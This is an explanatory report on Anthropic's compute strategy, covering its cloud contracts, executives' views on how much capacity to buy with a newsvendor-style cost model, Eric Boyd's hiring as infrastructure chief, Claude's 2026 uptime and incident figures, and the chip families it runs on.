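Anthropic calls its relationships with the three cloud companies "multifaceted and complex", and has warned investors that they could put their own AI products first if compute became scarce. They could afford to do so. According to Cape Fear Advisors, a year of Anthropic's minimum payments equals about 4 per cent of Alphabet's revenue, 2 per cent of Microsoft's and 1.5 per cent of Amazon's. If Google had to choose between serving its own Gemini models and serving Claude, losing Anthropic's payments would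 hurt, but not enough to determine its choice.

Amazon has a stronger reason to keep Anthropic supplied. At the end of September, Amazon valued its holding in Anthropic at $238.7 billion, more than twice what Anthropic must spend with it over ten years. Most of that value comes from the old loans, which can still convert into shares. Anthropic valued the same loans $15.7 billion lower, but on either valuation, Amazon would lose far more from a collapse in Anthropic's share price than it could gain by diverting some of its chips. Amazon's interests are divided, though, because it has a similar arrangement with OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival. In February, Amazon invested $50 billion in OpenAI and signed a $100 billion cloud deal with it, GeekWire reported.

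Anthropic can reduce its dependence on Google, Broadcom and Amazon with software it has spent years building, which assigns work to different chips at different suppliers. If one supplier falls short, Anthropic can shift some of the load to others. Its minimum spending commitments to Amazon and Google limit how much work it can move, because work moved away from either company no longer counts toward that company's minimum.

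Anthropic is also expanding Anthropic Direct, which it expects to make up "a growing share" of its investment in compute, according to Forlini. In dedicated buildings, Anthropic would not have to compete with a cloud company's own products for machines. But its cloud contracts will still be running in 2033, and Amazon's will run until 2036. Anthropic Direct also relies heavily on TPUs, so Anthropic will still depend on Google to design its chips and on Broadcom to supply them.

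## What Krishna Rao means by a disciplined approach

Krishna Rao did not explain what "disciplined" meant when he announced the April agreement with Google and Broadcom. He said more on the investor podcast Invest Like the Best, in the episode *Krishna Rao* (2026), released on 13 May. After two years as finance chief, he was still spending 30 to 40 per cent of his time on compute. "If you buy too much compute, you go out of business," he said, according to Sozai's transcript. A company that buys too little can't serve its customers and falls behind the best models.

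Rao used "disciplined" to describe how Anthropic makes this choice. His team estimates customer demand from the bottom up, adds the compute Anthropic needs to keep its models at the frontier, and then looks for contracts to match. He admitted that the estimates are sometimes wrong, and for that reason much of the approach deals with what happens when they are wrong.

### The cone of uncertainty

Rao and Dario Amodei both call the range of possible demand a "cone of uncertainty" because it widens the further ahead they look, which Rao attributed to compounding. A business that grows 4 per cent a week is 7.7 times as large after a year, while one that grows 5 per cent a week is 12.6 times as large. After two years, the figures are 59 and 160. A company that built for 5 per cent growth and got 4 would by then have 2.7 times the capacity it needed.

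Anthropic therefore plans around several possible outcomes rather than a single forecast. Rao's team picks points in the cone, one to two years ahead, and works backwards from each to the compute it would require. He wants Anthropic to "range towards the top end" of the outcomes. The team revises its view whenever something changes, because a new model can create demand that nobody expected a month earlier. Rao thinks quarterly forecasts are too slow for this.

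Rao had to learn to think this way. When he joined, Anthropic had about $250 million of run-rate revenue and planned to reach $1 billion, and he asked in what year. The company got close by the end of 2024. Rao said Amodei's revenue predictions had consistently been better than his own.

Asked what could push demand to the low end, Rao named slow adoption inside large organizations, an end to the gains from training larger models, and the loss of Anthropic's place at the frontier. The first two would probably hurt every AI company, so Anthropic would have trouble passing on spare capacity because its competitors would also have too much. If a competitor overtook Anthropic, that competitor might want the capacity.

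### Flexible contracts and flexible chips

Rao said Anthropic builds flexibility into its deals, but when the interviewer asked what that meant, he talked mainly about chips. He described the contracts as a "layer cake", with capacity starting at different times. Anthropic compares each offer on price, performance, location, length and start date. It uses the same process for short-term and long-term capacity, and sometimes turns down short-term offers.

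Spreading out the start dates limits the damage from a bad forecast. If demand falls short, Anthropic can skip the next contract and grow into the capacity it already has, but it must still meet the minimums in the contracts it has signed. Microsoft's contract, which is easier to cancel than Amazon's or Google's, comes closest to the flexibility Rao described.

There is better evidence of flexibility in how Anthropic uses its chips. Rao said the same chip can run customer requests in the morning and model development work that evening. Teams explain what they would do with more compute and what return they expect, and Anthropic can change the allocation quickly. The minimum amount of compute set aside for model development limits how much it can move to customers.

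Rao also said that each recent version of Opus processed tokens more efficiently than the one before, sometimes by a multiple, so the same machines could serve more people. He said Anthropic did not add much compute in the first quarter of 2026, when run-rate revenue more than tripled. Efficiency and reallocation must have absorbed much of that growth, but not all of it, since Anthropic tightened subscribers' limits in March.

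*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) quotes Anthropic's description of its compute in its prospectus as "a single, fungible pool". Anthropic also warns in the prospectus that if its needs change, it may be left with leased or dedicated infrastructure that suits them poorly. It can move chips between current uses more easily than it can adapt a data centre to future needs.

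### Amodei's warnings about buying too much

Amodei had made a similar argument on 3 December 2025, at the New York Times DealBook Summit. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic CEO Says Some Tech Firms Too Risky With AI Spending* (2025) reported that he described a "real dilemma" because data centres take years to set up and it is uncertain how fast AI's economic value will grow. Even after three years of roughly tenfold growth, he did not know whether Anthropic's revenue would reach $20 billion or $50 billion in 2026.

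He wanted to buy an amount that left Anthropic confident "even in the 10th percentile scenario", an outcome with only a one in ten chance of a worse one. He said the room for error depended on Anthropic's profit margins. He accused some competitors of "YOLOing", slang for taking reckless risks, and said a company could overextend itself by making so many deals that it needed $200 billion a year by 2027 or 2028. He didn't name any competitors, but Sources' *Anthropic's AI bubble 'YOLO' warning* took him to mean OpenAI.

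In February 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Amodei why he wasn't buying as much compute as possible if he believed AI would soon match "a country of geniuses in a data center". Amodei replied that he was confident about the technology but much less sure how soon the revenue would follow. He said it might take one or two years, or conceivably five.

His example started from the run-rate revenue of about $10 billion with which Anthropic began 2026. If that grew tenfold twice, it would reach $1 trillion at the end of 2027, and Anthropic could order $1 trillion of compute a year to match, or $5 trillion over five years. But if revenue came to only $800 billion, the company would go bankrupt, and no hedge could prevent that. Revenue would be $250 billion if it grew fivefold twice instead, or $100 billion if the second tenfold increase came a year late.

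The example is extreme, because nobody would sell Anthropic that much compute. The plan in it fails because the order uses up all the forecast revenue. A company that expected $1 trillion in revenue and ordered $300 billion of compute could still pay for it if revenue fell 70 per cent short, provided it had no other costs. Amodei said Anthropic had bought enough for strong growth but not for "the full 10x a year", and that things would have to go "pretty badly" before it was in financial trouble.

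He also said that by responsible he meant working out the risks first, not spending a smaller absolute amount. He had the impression that some other companies had not "written down the spreadsheet", but he offered no evidence about their planning, and his own spreadsheet isn't public.

### The decision as a formula

Operations researchers study a simple version of this choice called the newsvendor problem. A newsvendor orders papers before knowing how many people will want one, and unsold copies are worthless the next day. The economist Francis Edgeworth studied an early form in 1888 to work out how much cash a bank should hold against withdrawals.

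For compute, suppose a company buys capacity Q ahead of time at a price of c per unit. It does not know demand, D. If D turns out to be larger than Q, the company rents the shortfall later at a higher price, s. Its expected cost is

cQ + s × E[max(D − Q, 0)]

where E means the average over all the possible levels of demand, weighted by their probability.

One more unit of advance capacity costs c whatever happens. It saves s, but only if demand exceeds Q. The unit is therefore worth buying as long as the chance of needing it is greater than c/s. Expected cost is lowest at the smallest Q for which

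P(D ≤ Q) ≥ 1 − c/s

or, in words, for which the chance that demand does not exceed capacity reaches 1 − c/s.

Suppose demand is equally likely to be 3, 6 or 10 units. An order of 3 then has a one-third chance of covering demand, and an order of 6 has a two-thirds chance. If s is 1.25c, the formula requires a chance of at least 0.2, so the company should buy 3 units. If s is 2c, the required chance is 0.5, so it should buy 6. If s is 4c, the required chance is 0.75, so it should buy 10. The table gives the expected cost of each order as a multiple of c.

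| Price of renting later | Buy 3 | Buy 6 | Buy 10 | Best order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25c | 7.2 | 7.7 | 10.0 | 3 |
| 2c | 9.7 | 8.7 | 10.0 | 6 |
| 4c | 16.3 | 11.3 | 10.0 | 10 |

This example is only an illustration, since Anthropic has not published its model. The forecast is the same in every row, but the best order more than triples as later rental gets more expensive. Average demand is 6.3 units, which is far from the best order in the first and last rows. In experiments, people facing this problem tend to order too close to the average and to adjust their orders toward the most recent demand.

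Real contracts last for years. *To Reserve or Not to Reserve* (2013) examined cloud customers who could pay an upfront fee for a lower hourly rate or rent machines on demand. Reserving suited steady, long-lasting work, while renting on demand suited sporadic work. If renting later costs twice as much, a five-year commitment pays off if the company needs the machine for more than two and a half of those years. A growing company can therefore afford to leave some machines idle in the first year, but if demand falls for good, it may have to pay for idle machines until the contract ends.

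Prices can also fall after a company signs. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026), a scenario analysis, concluded that a lab with huge commitments financed at peak memory prices would have the largest exposure in the industry, while a lab that rented would gain a cost advantage. Under the formula, a company that expects s to be lower than c should buy nothing in advance.

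### When there is nothing to rent

Being able to rent later is a reason to order less now. *On the newsboy problem with an emergency supply option* (1996) found that the best advance order is smaller when a buyer has an emergency supplier.

If no machines are available to rent, the company must turn customers away, and each unit it is short costs it the margin that unit would have earned. If a unit of compute brings in revenue of p, this lost margin is p − c, which replaces the extra rent, s − c. The company should then buy until the probability that demand is at most Q reaches 1 − c/p.

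Amodei gave Patel a simplified example in which $50 billion of compute for customers supports $150 billion of revenue, and stressed that these were not Anthropic's real figures. In this example p equals 3c, so the required chance is two thirds. With demand of 3, 6 or 10, orders of 6 and 10 are then equally good. Any further loss from a shortage, such as customers leaving for good, makes 10 the better order. A company that earns 3c from a unit loses money by renting that unit at 4c, so the rental is worthwhile only if it helps keep the customer.

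A buyer often cannot know whether it will be able to rent. *Inventory and pricing decisions in a single-period problem involving risky supply* (Serel, 2008) studies a retailer whose second supplier might fail to deliver. Suppose a company has an even chance of finding machines at 2c, and each unit of demand it turns away costs 5c, including lost future business. Being a unit short then costs 3.5c on average, and the best order rises from 6 units to 10.

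The formula leaves out bankruptcy, which was Amodei's main concern. It treats the seventh idle unit as no worse than the first. Suppose each unit of demand brings in 3c, demand is only 3 units, and the company has no other costs. It earns 9c, which is enough to pay for 6 units but 1c short of paying for 10. If each unit of demand brings in only 2c, the shortfall on 10 units grows to 4c. Higher margins therefore leave more room for error, as does cash in the bank.

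Margins and cash also let Anthropic plan for the top of the range, as Rao wants, while staying safe near the bottom, as Amodei wants. A company can order for high demand if it could still pay for the order when demand turns out to be low. Rao said Anthropic had raised $75 billion since he joined and expected another $50 billion from Amazon and Google, more to prepare for the cone of uncertainty than to cover losses. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the company had $131 billion on hand by October, against compute commitments of roughly $800 billion over many years.

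### When chips can change jobs

The example so far has only one kind of demand. *Decision-Focused Bias Correction for Fluid Approximation* (2025) covers a more general version with several types of customers and capacity, where managers set capacity first and assign it after they see demand.

Suppose customers will need either 2 or 6 units, with equal probability, and so will researchers. A unit costs c to buy now and 3c to rent later. If each group has its own chips, the company should buy 6 units for each, for a total of 12c. If the groups share chips and their needs are independent, the company should buy only 8 units. There is a one-in-four chance that both groups need 6, in which case it rents the other 4, so the expected cost is 11c.

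The saving depends on whether the two needs rise and fall together. If they always do, the company still has to buy 12 units and saves nothing. If one is high whenever the other is low, 8 units are always enough and the cost is 8c. *Multi-location Newsvendor* (2026) reports that research on sharing stock between locations has reached the same conclusion, and has also found that more variable demand does not always mean larger savings.

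Anthropic can shift chips between training and serving customers within a day, because training can wait until customers are asleep. But the two needs are more likely to grow together over several years, since success with customers gives the company both the money and a reason to train larger models. Shifting chips should therefore help more with daily peaks in demand than with a mistaken forecast made 18 months earlier.

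Flexible chips can also justify a larger order. In the original example, with rental at 2c, the best order was 6 units, assuming spare capacity was worthless. If researchers can get 0.6c of value from each spare unit, the best order becomes 10. But the company has to pay the rent now, and the research may not bring in revenue for months or years. Amodei told Patel that a company that orders too much ends up unprofitable with "all the compute for research in the world".

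### Discipline and thrift

In Rao's and Amodei's sense, a disciplined company works out the range of demand, the cost of each mistake and the loss it could survive, then buys the amount they imply, even if it is enormous. Thrift, by contrast, means trying to keep the bill small. When later rental costs 4c, a seemingly thrifty order of 3 units costs 16.3c on average, compared with 10c for the largest order.

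Amodei sounded thrifty in December 2025, when he told Fortune he would "rather have the largest revenue than the largest data center" (Garfinkle, 2026, *Anthropic's confidential S-1 signals summer AI IPO race could heat up fast*). Two months later he told Patel that Anthropic was spending somewhat less than some competitors but was still buying "a hell of a lot". The size of Anthropic's commitments alone is weak evidence of whether it is disciplined.

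Profit is also weak evidence of discipline, because it may mean the company bought too little compute. Amodei argued that an AI company makes a profit when it has underestimated demand and a loss when it has overestimated it. In his simplified case, a company spends $100 billion on compute, uses half of it to serve customers, and earns $150 billion in revenue, for a profit of $50 billion. If customers want less than expected, more compute goes to research and the profit shrinks or disappears. If they want more, profit rises and research gets less compute.

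A large bill for short-term rental can mislead in the same way. If rental costs 2c per unit, a company is right to order 6 units. One time in three, demand will be 10 units, and the company will pay 14c for capacity that would have cost 10c if it had known to order it all in advance. Only several such surprises would suggest that the forecasts were bad. The following evidence would be more useful.

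| What to look at | Evidence of discipline | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| A weak year | Cash and revenue would cover the fixed payments | Payments depend on fast growth or new investors |
| Contract terms | Anthropic can delay, cancel or sublet capacity | Large minimums start together and cannot be reduced |
| Short-term rental | It covers unusually high demand, then shrinks | It keeps recurring for demand Anthropic had forecast |
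| Offers refused | Anthropic rejects capacity with a poor return | Anthropic takes whatever is available |
| Timing of orders | Orders follow forecasts made beforehand | Orders jump after every good quarter |
| Use of capacity | Chips move quickly to other work | Leased machines sit idle or suit the work badly |

A weak year would be the most important test, because both men's main claim is that Anthropic could survive one. That would be difficult because, as Kahn noted, its customers can leave at any time. The offers of capacity that Anthropic refuses are the hardest to check from outside. Rao said the company turns some down but gave no examples.

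The timing of the April agreements is harder to interpret. They followed a quarter of extraordinary growth, so Anthropic may have been chasing recent demand, but a sensible forecaster would also have raised its estimates after that quarter. Short-term rental is clearer evidence. Rao said in May that near-term capacity becomes a smaller fraction of what is available as the compute base grows, yet it accounted for about half of Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter. Because this capacity is expensive, its share of spending is larger than its share of the machines, but that is still a large share for temporary capacity.

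### Whether the word could fit any purchase

A sceptic could say that Anthropic would call itself disciplined whatever it had bought. It could describe an order that fell short of demand as prudent, and one that exceeded demand as preparation for growth, with researchers using the spare chips. The formula has the same weakness. Orders of 3, 6 and 10 are each best at some rental price, so anyone who can choose the price and the probabilities afterwards can defend any of them.

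Amodei's statements allow for this. In December he spoke of 2026 revenue of $20 billion or $50 billion, roughly two to six times the level at the end of 2025. In February he said Anthropic's purchases would not cover tenfold growth, but in May he said it had planned for tenfold growth. He may have been talking about different years, or about revenue on one occasion and capacity on the other. According to Garfinkle, run-rate revenue had reached $47 billion by May, so the December range was probably too low.

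The best reply is that Anthropic cannot choose all the inputs afterwards. Its contracts fix the minimum payments and the dates, and other buyers help set the price of short-term capacity. Anthropic would also fail Amodei's 10th percentile standard if it signed commitments it couldn't pay for in a bad year. An outsider can test this before demand is known by assuming a low growth rate and comparing the resulting revenue, plus cash, with the payments due.

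This makes the claim about survival testable, but not the stronger claim that Anthropic bought the right amount. To judge that, an outsider would need the probabilities Anthropic used before signing each contract. Industry-wide demand data would help only a little, and *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) found even that data too scarce for good independent forecasts.

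## The hiring of Eric Boyd as head of infrastructure

Eric Boyd started at Anthropic on 7 April 2026, the day after the company announced its agreement with Google and Broadcom. He wrote on LinkedIn that he would be "leading the Infrastructure team", according to Thurrott's *Anthropic Hires Microsoft AI Executive*. Rahul Patil, Anthropic's chief technology officer, announced the hire the same day. According to CRN's *Anthropic Taps Microsoft Azure AI Veteran For Infrastructure Role*, Patil said Boyd would build and scale the infrastructure Anthropic needed for research and product development, and that Boyd's experience would help the company "meet record demand from customers around the world".

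Patil presented the hire as a response to demand. The Decoder's *Anthropic hires Microsoft's Azure AI chief to fix its infrastructure problems* also linked the hire to Anthropic's trouble keeping its services running.

Anthropic had probably settled the hire before the two announcements, which came a day apart. GeekWire had already reported that Boyd was leaving Microsoft and had promised "more to come next week". The new TPUs were not due until 2027, so his immediate problem was getting more out of the machines Anthropic already had.

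### Career before Anthropic

Boyd has a computer science degree from MIT. He worked at Yahoo for about nine years according to CRN, or ten according to Redmond Magazine's *Anthropic Names Former Microsoft Azure AI Executive Eric Boyd as Infrastructure Chief*. He left in 2008 as vice president of platform engineering, then ran engineering at Mochi Media, an advertising startup, before joining Microsoft in 2009.

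Boyd's first job at Microsoft was to create a search advertising team in Silicon Valley, according to an event biography, MIT Technology Review's *Eric Boyd*. In 2011 he moved to Bellevue, near Seattle, to lead development of Bing Ads. His teams built the systems that selected and delivered the paid results on Microsoft's search engine. Like a system that serves a language model, an ad system has to answer huge numbers of requests quickly and loses money whenever it fails.

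Boyd took over Microsoft's AI Platform group in 2015. GeekWire reported that he became its president that year. But the event biography, written about ten years after he joined Microsoft, gives his title as corporate vice president, so he probably became president later. In 2018 Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, chose him to lead the AI team at Azure, the company's cloud business. In January 2025 Nadella moved Boyd's group into a new division under Jay Parikh, a former Meta executive, according to MSPowerUser's *Jay Parikh, former Meta exec, helms Microsoft's new AI division*.

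The AI Platform group deployed other developers' models and tuned them to run efficiently, according to Microsoft's profile *Eric Boyd*. The group sold access to OpenAI's models through the Azure OpenAI Service, offered tools for building AI applications, and managed GPU clusters for teams across Microsoft.

The group also supported Anthropic's models on Azure. According to Redmond Magazine, this gave Boyd detailed knowledge of Anthropic's technical requirements. He can't have had long to acquire it, since Anthropic announced its agreement with Microsoft only in November 2025, less than five months before he left, and he had worked with OpenAI's models for much longer.

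### From a customer's request to a reply

A platform group runs everything between a finished model and its users. The work is easiest to follow by tracing a single request, and Anthropic's incident notices show what happens when a step fails.

The request first reaches software that checks who sent it and whether that customer has any allowance or credit left. A fault in these checks can stop everything else. On 11 March, routine maintenance severely slowed Anthropic's main application database for almost three hours. Requests on claude.ai failed and Claude Code users could not sign in, according to *Incident History* (2026), a copy of Anthropic's notices. API customers were unaffected. Pingoru reported that in October, Anthropic refused requests from some organizations because it had wrongly recorded that they had reached their spending limits.

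A router then chooses a group of machines that has the requested model loaded. The largest models don't fit on one chip, so each copy runs on several, and a popular model needs many copies in different data centres. The router looks for machines that are not too busy or too far away. Returning to a machine that handled the earlier part of the conversation also helps, because it may still have the text in its prompt cache. For a coding agent with a long history, a poor choice of machine can mean processing the whole session again.

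Next, a scheduler combines the request with other users' requests into a batch. The chips process the customer's text all at once, then produce the reply one token at a time. For each token, they have to read the model's numbers from memory, which usually takes longer than the arithmetic for a single user. Batching lets one reading serve all the users in the batch.

If a step takes 20 milliseconds and serves one user, that user gets 50 tokens a second, which is also the machine's total output. If 40 users share each step and it slows to 25 milliseconds, each user gets 40 tokens a second and the machine produces 1,600. Larger batches serve more people with the same chips, but replies are slower. Memory limits the batch size because every conversation in the batch takes up space.

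The platform also has to adjust the number of copies of each model as demand changes. Loading a large model takes time, so it has to start new copies before they are needed. An ordinary website can rent extra servers within minutes, but when an AI company's accelerators are all busy, adding a copy of one model means running fewer copies of another or doing less research. Anthropic (2026) reported on its status page that Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 returned "overloaded" errors for four minutes on 10 November.

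Spare capacity makes a service more reliable even if nobody improves the software. If machines fail, the router sends their work elsewhere, which engineers call failover, but this works only when the other machines have room. Suppose a company has ten equal clusters, each 95 per cent full, and loses one. The remaining nine have to carry 9.5 clusters' worth of work, so they lack room for about 5 per cent of requests. If the clusters had been 85 per cent full, the nine would have had to carry only 8.5 clusters' worth, and customers might have noticed nothing.

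Recovery times can also vary between models. When several models failed on the morning of 5 June, Opus 4.6 recovered after 17 minutes and Opus 4.5 after two hours and 21 minutes, according to Anthropic.

Finally, engineers monitor error rates and response times so that they can act before customers complain. Anthropic's public notices have sometimes been slow. Fable 5 began returning errors at 20:00 UTC on 14 August, and Anthropic posted its first notice almost four hours later, according to Pingoru's *Claude.ai Outage History* (2026). The engineers' own alarms may have gone off much sooner. Earlier that day, a certificate problem had kept some customers from opening Anthropic's status page. But when three models failed on 23 October, Anthropic posted a notice within nine minutes.

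### Which of Boyd's skills carry over

Most of these steps work the same way whether the model is GPT or Claude. Boyd had spent years running many models for many business customers, and Anthropic needed that experience as it gained more large accounts.

His work for Microsoft's internal teams may be just as useful. A group that manages GPU clusters for a whole company has to decide who gets machines when several teams want them and move work around without breaking anything. Anthropic faces the same problems when it shifts chips between researchers and customers during the day. Boyd also knows the internal workings of Microsoft Azure, one of Anthropic's three main clouds.

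Other parts of the job were probably newer to him. His Microsoft group mainly deployed models that other companies had trained, while Patil wanted him to support Anthropic's research too. A single failure can interrupt a large training run because thousands of chips are working on one calculation, whereas an inference service that loses a machine can send the next request to another. Claude also runs on Google's and Amazon's accelerators, while Microsoft's description of his group mentions only GPUs.

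### Where the job ends

Infrastructure is one of several departments at Anthropic. When Anthropic hired Patil from the payments company Stripe, it said he would oversee product, compute, infrastructure, inference, data science and security. Because inference is listed separately from infrastructure, someone else at Anthropic may handle some of the work Boyd did at Microsoft.

At the same time, the company brought product engineering, infrastructure and inference closer together, according to KnowTechie. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, moved from chief technology officer to chief architect. He continued to lead pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model, and took on the infrastructure for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results.

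Two other leaders work close to Boyd's area. Todd Underwood is head of reliability. Katelyn Lesse said in Sequoia Capital's *Anthropic’s Katelyn Lesse & Angela Jiang* that the Platform team runs both the public APIs and the internal infrastructure for Anthropic's products. Any of these teams could be responsible for fixing a customer's failed request.

Co-founder Tom Brown's compute team handles the separate job of buying capacity, and Krishna Rao spends a large part of his own time on it. In May, Anthropic also hired Ross Nordeen, a co-founder of Elon Musk's xAI who had earlier built supercomputing capacity at Tesla. He said he had joined to "focus on compute", according to *Anthropic’s 5 Huge Hires From OpenAI, Google, Microsoft And xAI In 2026* (Haranas, 2026).

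Anthropic also wants to design its own chips. In August it hired Amir Salek, a founder of Google's custom chip program, who ran the TPU business until 2022 and delivered its first seven generations. He joined the compute team and reports to James Bradbury, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Taps Google Chip Veteran as Part of Push Into Hardware* (2026). Custom chips could help Anthropic cope with supply shortages and fit its own needs better. They will not relieve the 2026 shortage, because Anthropic is still recruiting its chip team and is years from filling a data centre with its own chips.

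Other people are responsible for the buildings. Tim Hughes became head of energy, leasing and land in February, two months before Boyd arrived. He secures sites, leases and power, and previously worked on data centres at Meta for more than eight years and then at the developer Stack Infrastructure for six. John M. Wilson, Google's head of data centre design, joined in October, according to *Google's head of data center design has jumped ship to Anthropic* (Udinmwen, 2026). The TechRadar article connected the move to Anthropic's plans for data centres in Europe, the Middle East and Africa.

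Hughes and Wilson can help determine where machines will go in 2028. Salek can help determine what they might contain, and Brown's team how many Anthropic can get. Boyd's team has to make machines useful once they are running.

Only some of the reporting lines are public. Patil reports to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, according to KnowTechie. Boyd presumably reports to Patil, who announced his appointment and oversees infrastructure, but accounts of the hire do not name his manager. It is also unclear whether Underwood works for Boyd or alongside him, and how Patil's responsibility for compute relates to Brown's. *Anthropic*, an unofficial chart by the news outlet The Information, shows 64 powerful people at the company.

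These gaps matter for judging Boyd's work. He is responsible for most of Claude's uptime if Underwood and the inference engineers report to him, but he may control only part of it if they don't.

### Reliability from April to December

The table below extends the 90-day uptime figures for the first quarter into the summer. The figures for 16 April come from Remote OpenClaw's *Is Claude down?* (2026), which copied them from the status page. The last column shows how many days in each period came after Boyd started.

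| 90 days ending | claude.ai | Claude API | Claude Code | Days with Boyd in the job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 March | 98.89% | 99.04% | 99.27% | 0 |
| 16 April | 98.73% | 98.94% | 99.11% | 10 |
| 10 June | 98.82% | 99.17% | 99.02% | 65 |
| 26 August | 99.36% | 99.46% | 99.38% | 90 |

Reliability hardly changed during Boyd's first two months. The API improved a little, while Claude Code got worse. It had been much better at the start of March, when AIgazine reported uptime of about 99.72 per cent, apparently over 30 days.

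Downtime fell by nearly half over the summer. For claude.ai, the April figure is equivalent to about 27 hours of downtime in 90 days and the August figure to about 14. API downtime fell from 23 hours to 12. But claude.ai still had more than 60 times the downtime of a cloud service that meets the usual 99.99 per cent uptime.

Incident counts tell a similar story, with a delay. Pingoru's figures for claude.ai are as follows.

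| Month in 2026 | Incidents | Hours with an incident open |
|---|---|---|
| April | 36 | 40 |
| May | 36 | 52 |
| June | 43 | 365 |
| July | 44 | 63 |
| August | 22 | 30 |
| September | 9 | 11 |
| October, to the 25th | 9 | 9 |

The table shows that an incident was open for 365 hours in June, about half the month, but the service was not down for all that time. If it had been, the 90-day uptime figure for late August would have been below 84 per cent instead of 99.36. Anthropic must have left at least one minor incident open for a long time. The table also overstates the length of ordinary outages. On 21 July, for example, several models returned errors for just under an hour, but the incident stayed open for two hours and 43 minutes while engineers watched the recovery.

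July had the most incidents of any month, even though it falls within the 90 days used to calculate the better August uptime figure. Many July notices concerned only one or two models, including Opus 5 and Haiku 4.5, for an hour or less, so a customer who could switch to another model would have lost little.

Counts from before April are harder to compare, because each tracker divides incidents differently. status.c3.la's *Claude AI* (2026) listed 18 in the 30 days to about 25 January. IsDown's *Claude Outage History* (2026) counted 183 between October 2025 and about 20 April, or roughly 27 a month. One Pingoru page lists 218 incidents for claude.ai alone since April, but another lists only 166 for all of Anthropic's services since mid-March. The fall from 44 incidents in July to nine in September is too large for such differences to explain, especially since both numbers come from the same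 page.

Serious failures still happened, including one on 29 September that began at 14:00 UTC with errors on claude.ai, the API, Claude Code and Anthropic's Cowork product. Engineers brought the errors under control in 36 minutes, but another fault then stopped many people from signing in or starting new chats. Anthropic advised users who were signed in not to sign out. Service returned to normal after 59 minutes, although some messages sent during the failure may have been lost.

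The next disruption was on 13 November, when users had trouble signing in during the morning (UTC). A wider failure then affected claude.ai, the API and Claude Code for about two and a half hours. Some scheduled tasks ran more than two hours late, and others did not run. Anthropic did not give a cause in its notices.

Even so, that fortnight had far fewer incidents than the one before Boyd joined. Anthropic resolved eight between 3 and 17 November, compared with 24 between 17 and 31 March. One of the eight was a Microsoft 365 failure that Anthropic could not have fixed, which stopped Claude from reading customers' mail and calendars. Another affected only purchases and plan changes.

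Anthropic had another billing problem on 2 December. It was slow to apply credits that customers had bought, so some of them could not use Claude, according to outages.live's *Anthropic* (2026).

### How much of the improvement is Boyd's

Claude became more reliable between three and six months after Boyd arrived, which is when a new head of infrastructure's work might show results. Such a person can do little in the first few weeks except learn the system and set priorities.

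New capacity would have produced the same pattern. Amazon's new Trainium chips were due over the same months, and Anthropic had announced its deal with SpaceX in May. In the example of the ten clusters, a failure that caused a visible outage when the clusters were 95 per cent full went unnoticed when they were 85 per cent full. Anthropic could have gained that much spare capacity from new machines without changing how it ran them.

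Demand was growing too, so adding machines did not necessarily create more spare capacity. In October, dpa-AFX's *Anthropic Faces Cloud Capacity Challenges As AI Spending Soars* (2026) reported that the company was still struggling to get enough capacity from Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Yet Claude had only nine incidents in September. This is some evidence that better engineering helped, because a company with little spare capacity can't rely on it to recover from faults. The evidence isn't conclusive, since short-term rentals may have eased the shortage by then.

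Boyd was not responsible for all of the engineering either. Lesse describes the public APIs as belonging to the Platform team. Anthropic moved one of them, the Messages API, from the programming language Python to Rust and reduced its processor use by 70 per cent. TechRepublic's *Anthropic Used Claude to Rebuild Its API in Rust* (2026) reports that Claude did the coding in about a week, but verifying it took months. The saving was in ordinary processors, so it would not have relieved a shortage of accelerators.

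Some failures began outside Anthropic, so a month with few incidents can partly reflect its suppliers' reliability. A cloud provider's problem disrupted Claude Code on the web and Cowork on 28 August, and in September a Windows update broke part of Cowork until Microsoft released a fix.

An outsider could separate these explanations with data on the cause of each incident and how full the machines were at the time. If failures became rarer while the machines stayed equally full, engineering would deserve most of the credit. Anthropic's notices usually include neither kind of data. Even with both, the credit could not be divided cleanly, because customers can't use a new cluster until engineers have connected it, loaded the models and tested failover. If Boyd's team did that work, he also deserves some of the credit for the benefit of the new capacity.

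Boyd has said little in public about any of this. In June he wrote on LinkedIn that he had been telling people he was "working in the future", because he had used Fable 5 for two months before its release. He praised the model in the post but did not explain how Anthropic had changed the systems that run it.

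## Running Claude on four families of chips

Eric Boyd took over an unusual mix of hardware. Anthropic runs the same models on Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs and GPUs from both Nvidia and AMD, and customers can't tell which of them will process a question. This "diversified hardware strategy", as Anthropic calls it, allows much of the flexibility that Krishna Rao described, but it also requires engineers to solve several versions of the same problem.

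### How the chips differ

An accelerator needs circuits that multiply numbers, memory fast enough to supply them with data, links to other chips, and software that translates the model's code into instructions for that chip.

TPUs and Trainium chips do most of their arithmetic in large grids of simple multiplying circuits, called systolic arrays. Each number passes from cell to cell, so the chip fetches it from memory once and uses it many times. This saves energy, but the software has to plan in advance how data will move, and small or irregular calculations leave much of the grid idle. A GPU has many smaller processors, each with its own matrix unit, and it schedules more of the work while the program is running. Programmers find it easier to try something unusual on a GPU.

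The table gives the makers' figures for recent generations. A terabyte (TB) is 1,000 gigabytes (GB).

| Chip | Memory | Memory bandwidth | Chips in one fast-linked group | Main software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Trainium3 | 144 GB | 4.9 TB a second | 144 | Neuron |
| Google Ironwood TPU | 192 GB | 7.4 TB a second | 9,216 | XLA, often with JAX |
| Nvidia Blackwell Ultra | 288 GB | 8 TB a second | 72 | CUDA |
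| AMD MI355X | 288 GB | 8 TB a second | 8 | ROCm |
| AMD MI455X | 432 GB | 19.6 TB a second | 72 | ROCm |

The last row overstates AMD's competitiveness, because Anthropic will not receive the MI455X in quantity until 2027, when the chip will compete with Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin generation.

Suppose a model takes up 1,000 gigabytes. Holding it requires at least seven Trainium3 chips, six Ironwoods, four Blackwell Ultras or three MI455Xs, not counting the memory needed for customers' conversations. To produce a token, each chip reads its own part of the model from memory, which would take about 29 milliseconds with seven Trainium3s and about 31 with four Blackwell Ultras. (Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, so their real times are shorter.) A Blackwell Ultra is much more powerful than a Trainium3, but the group of Trainium3s is slightly faster for this job,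 so the buyer should compare the prices of the groups.

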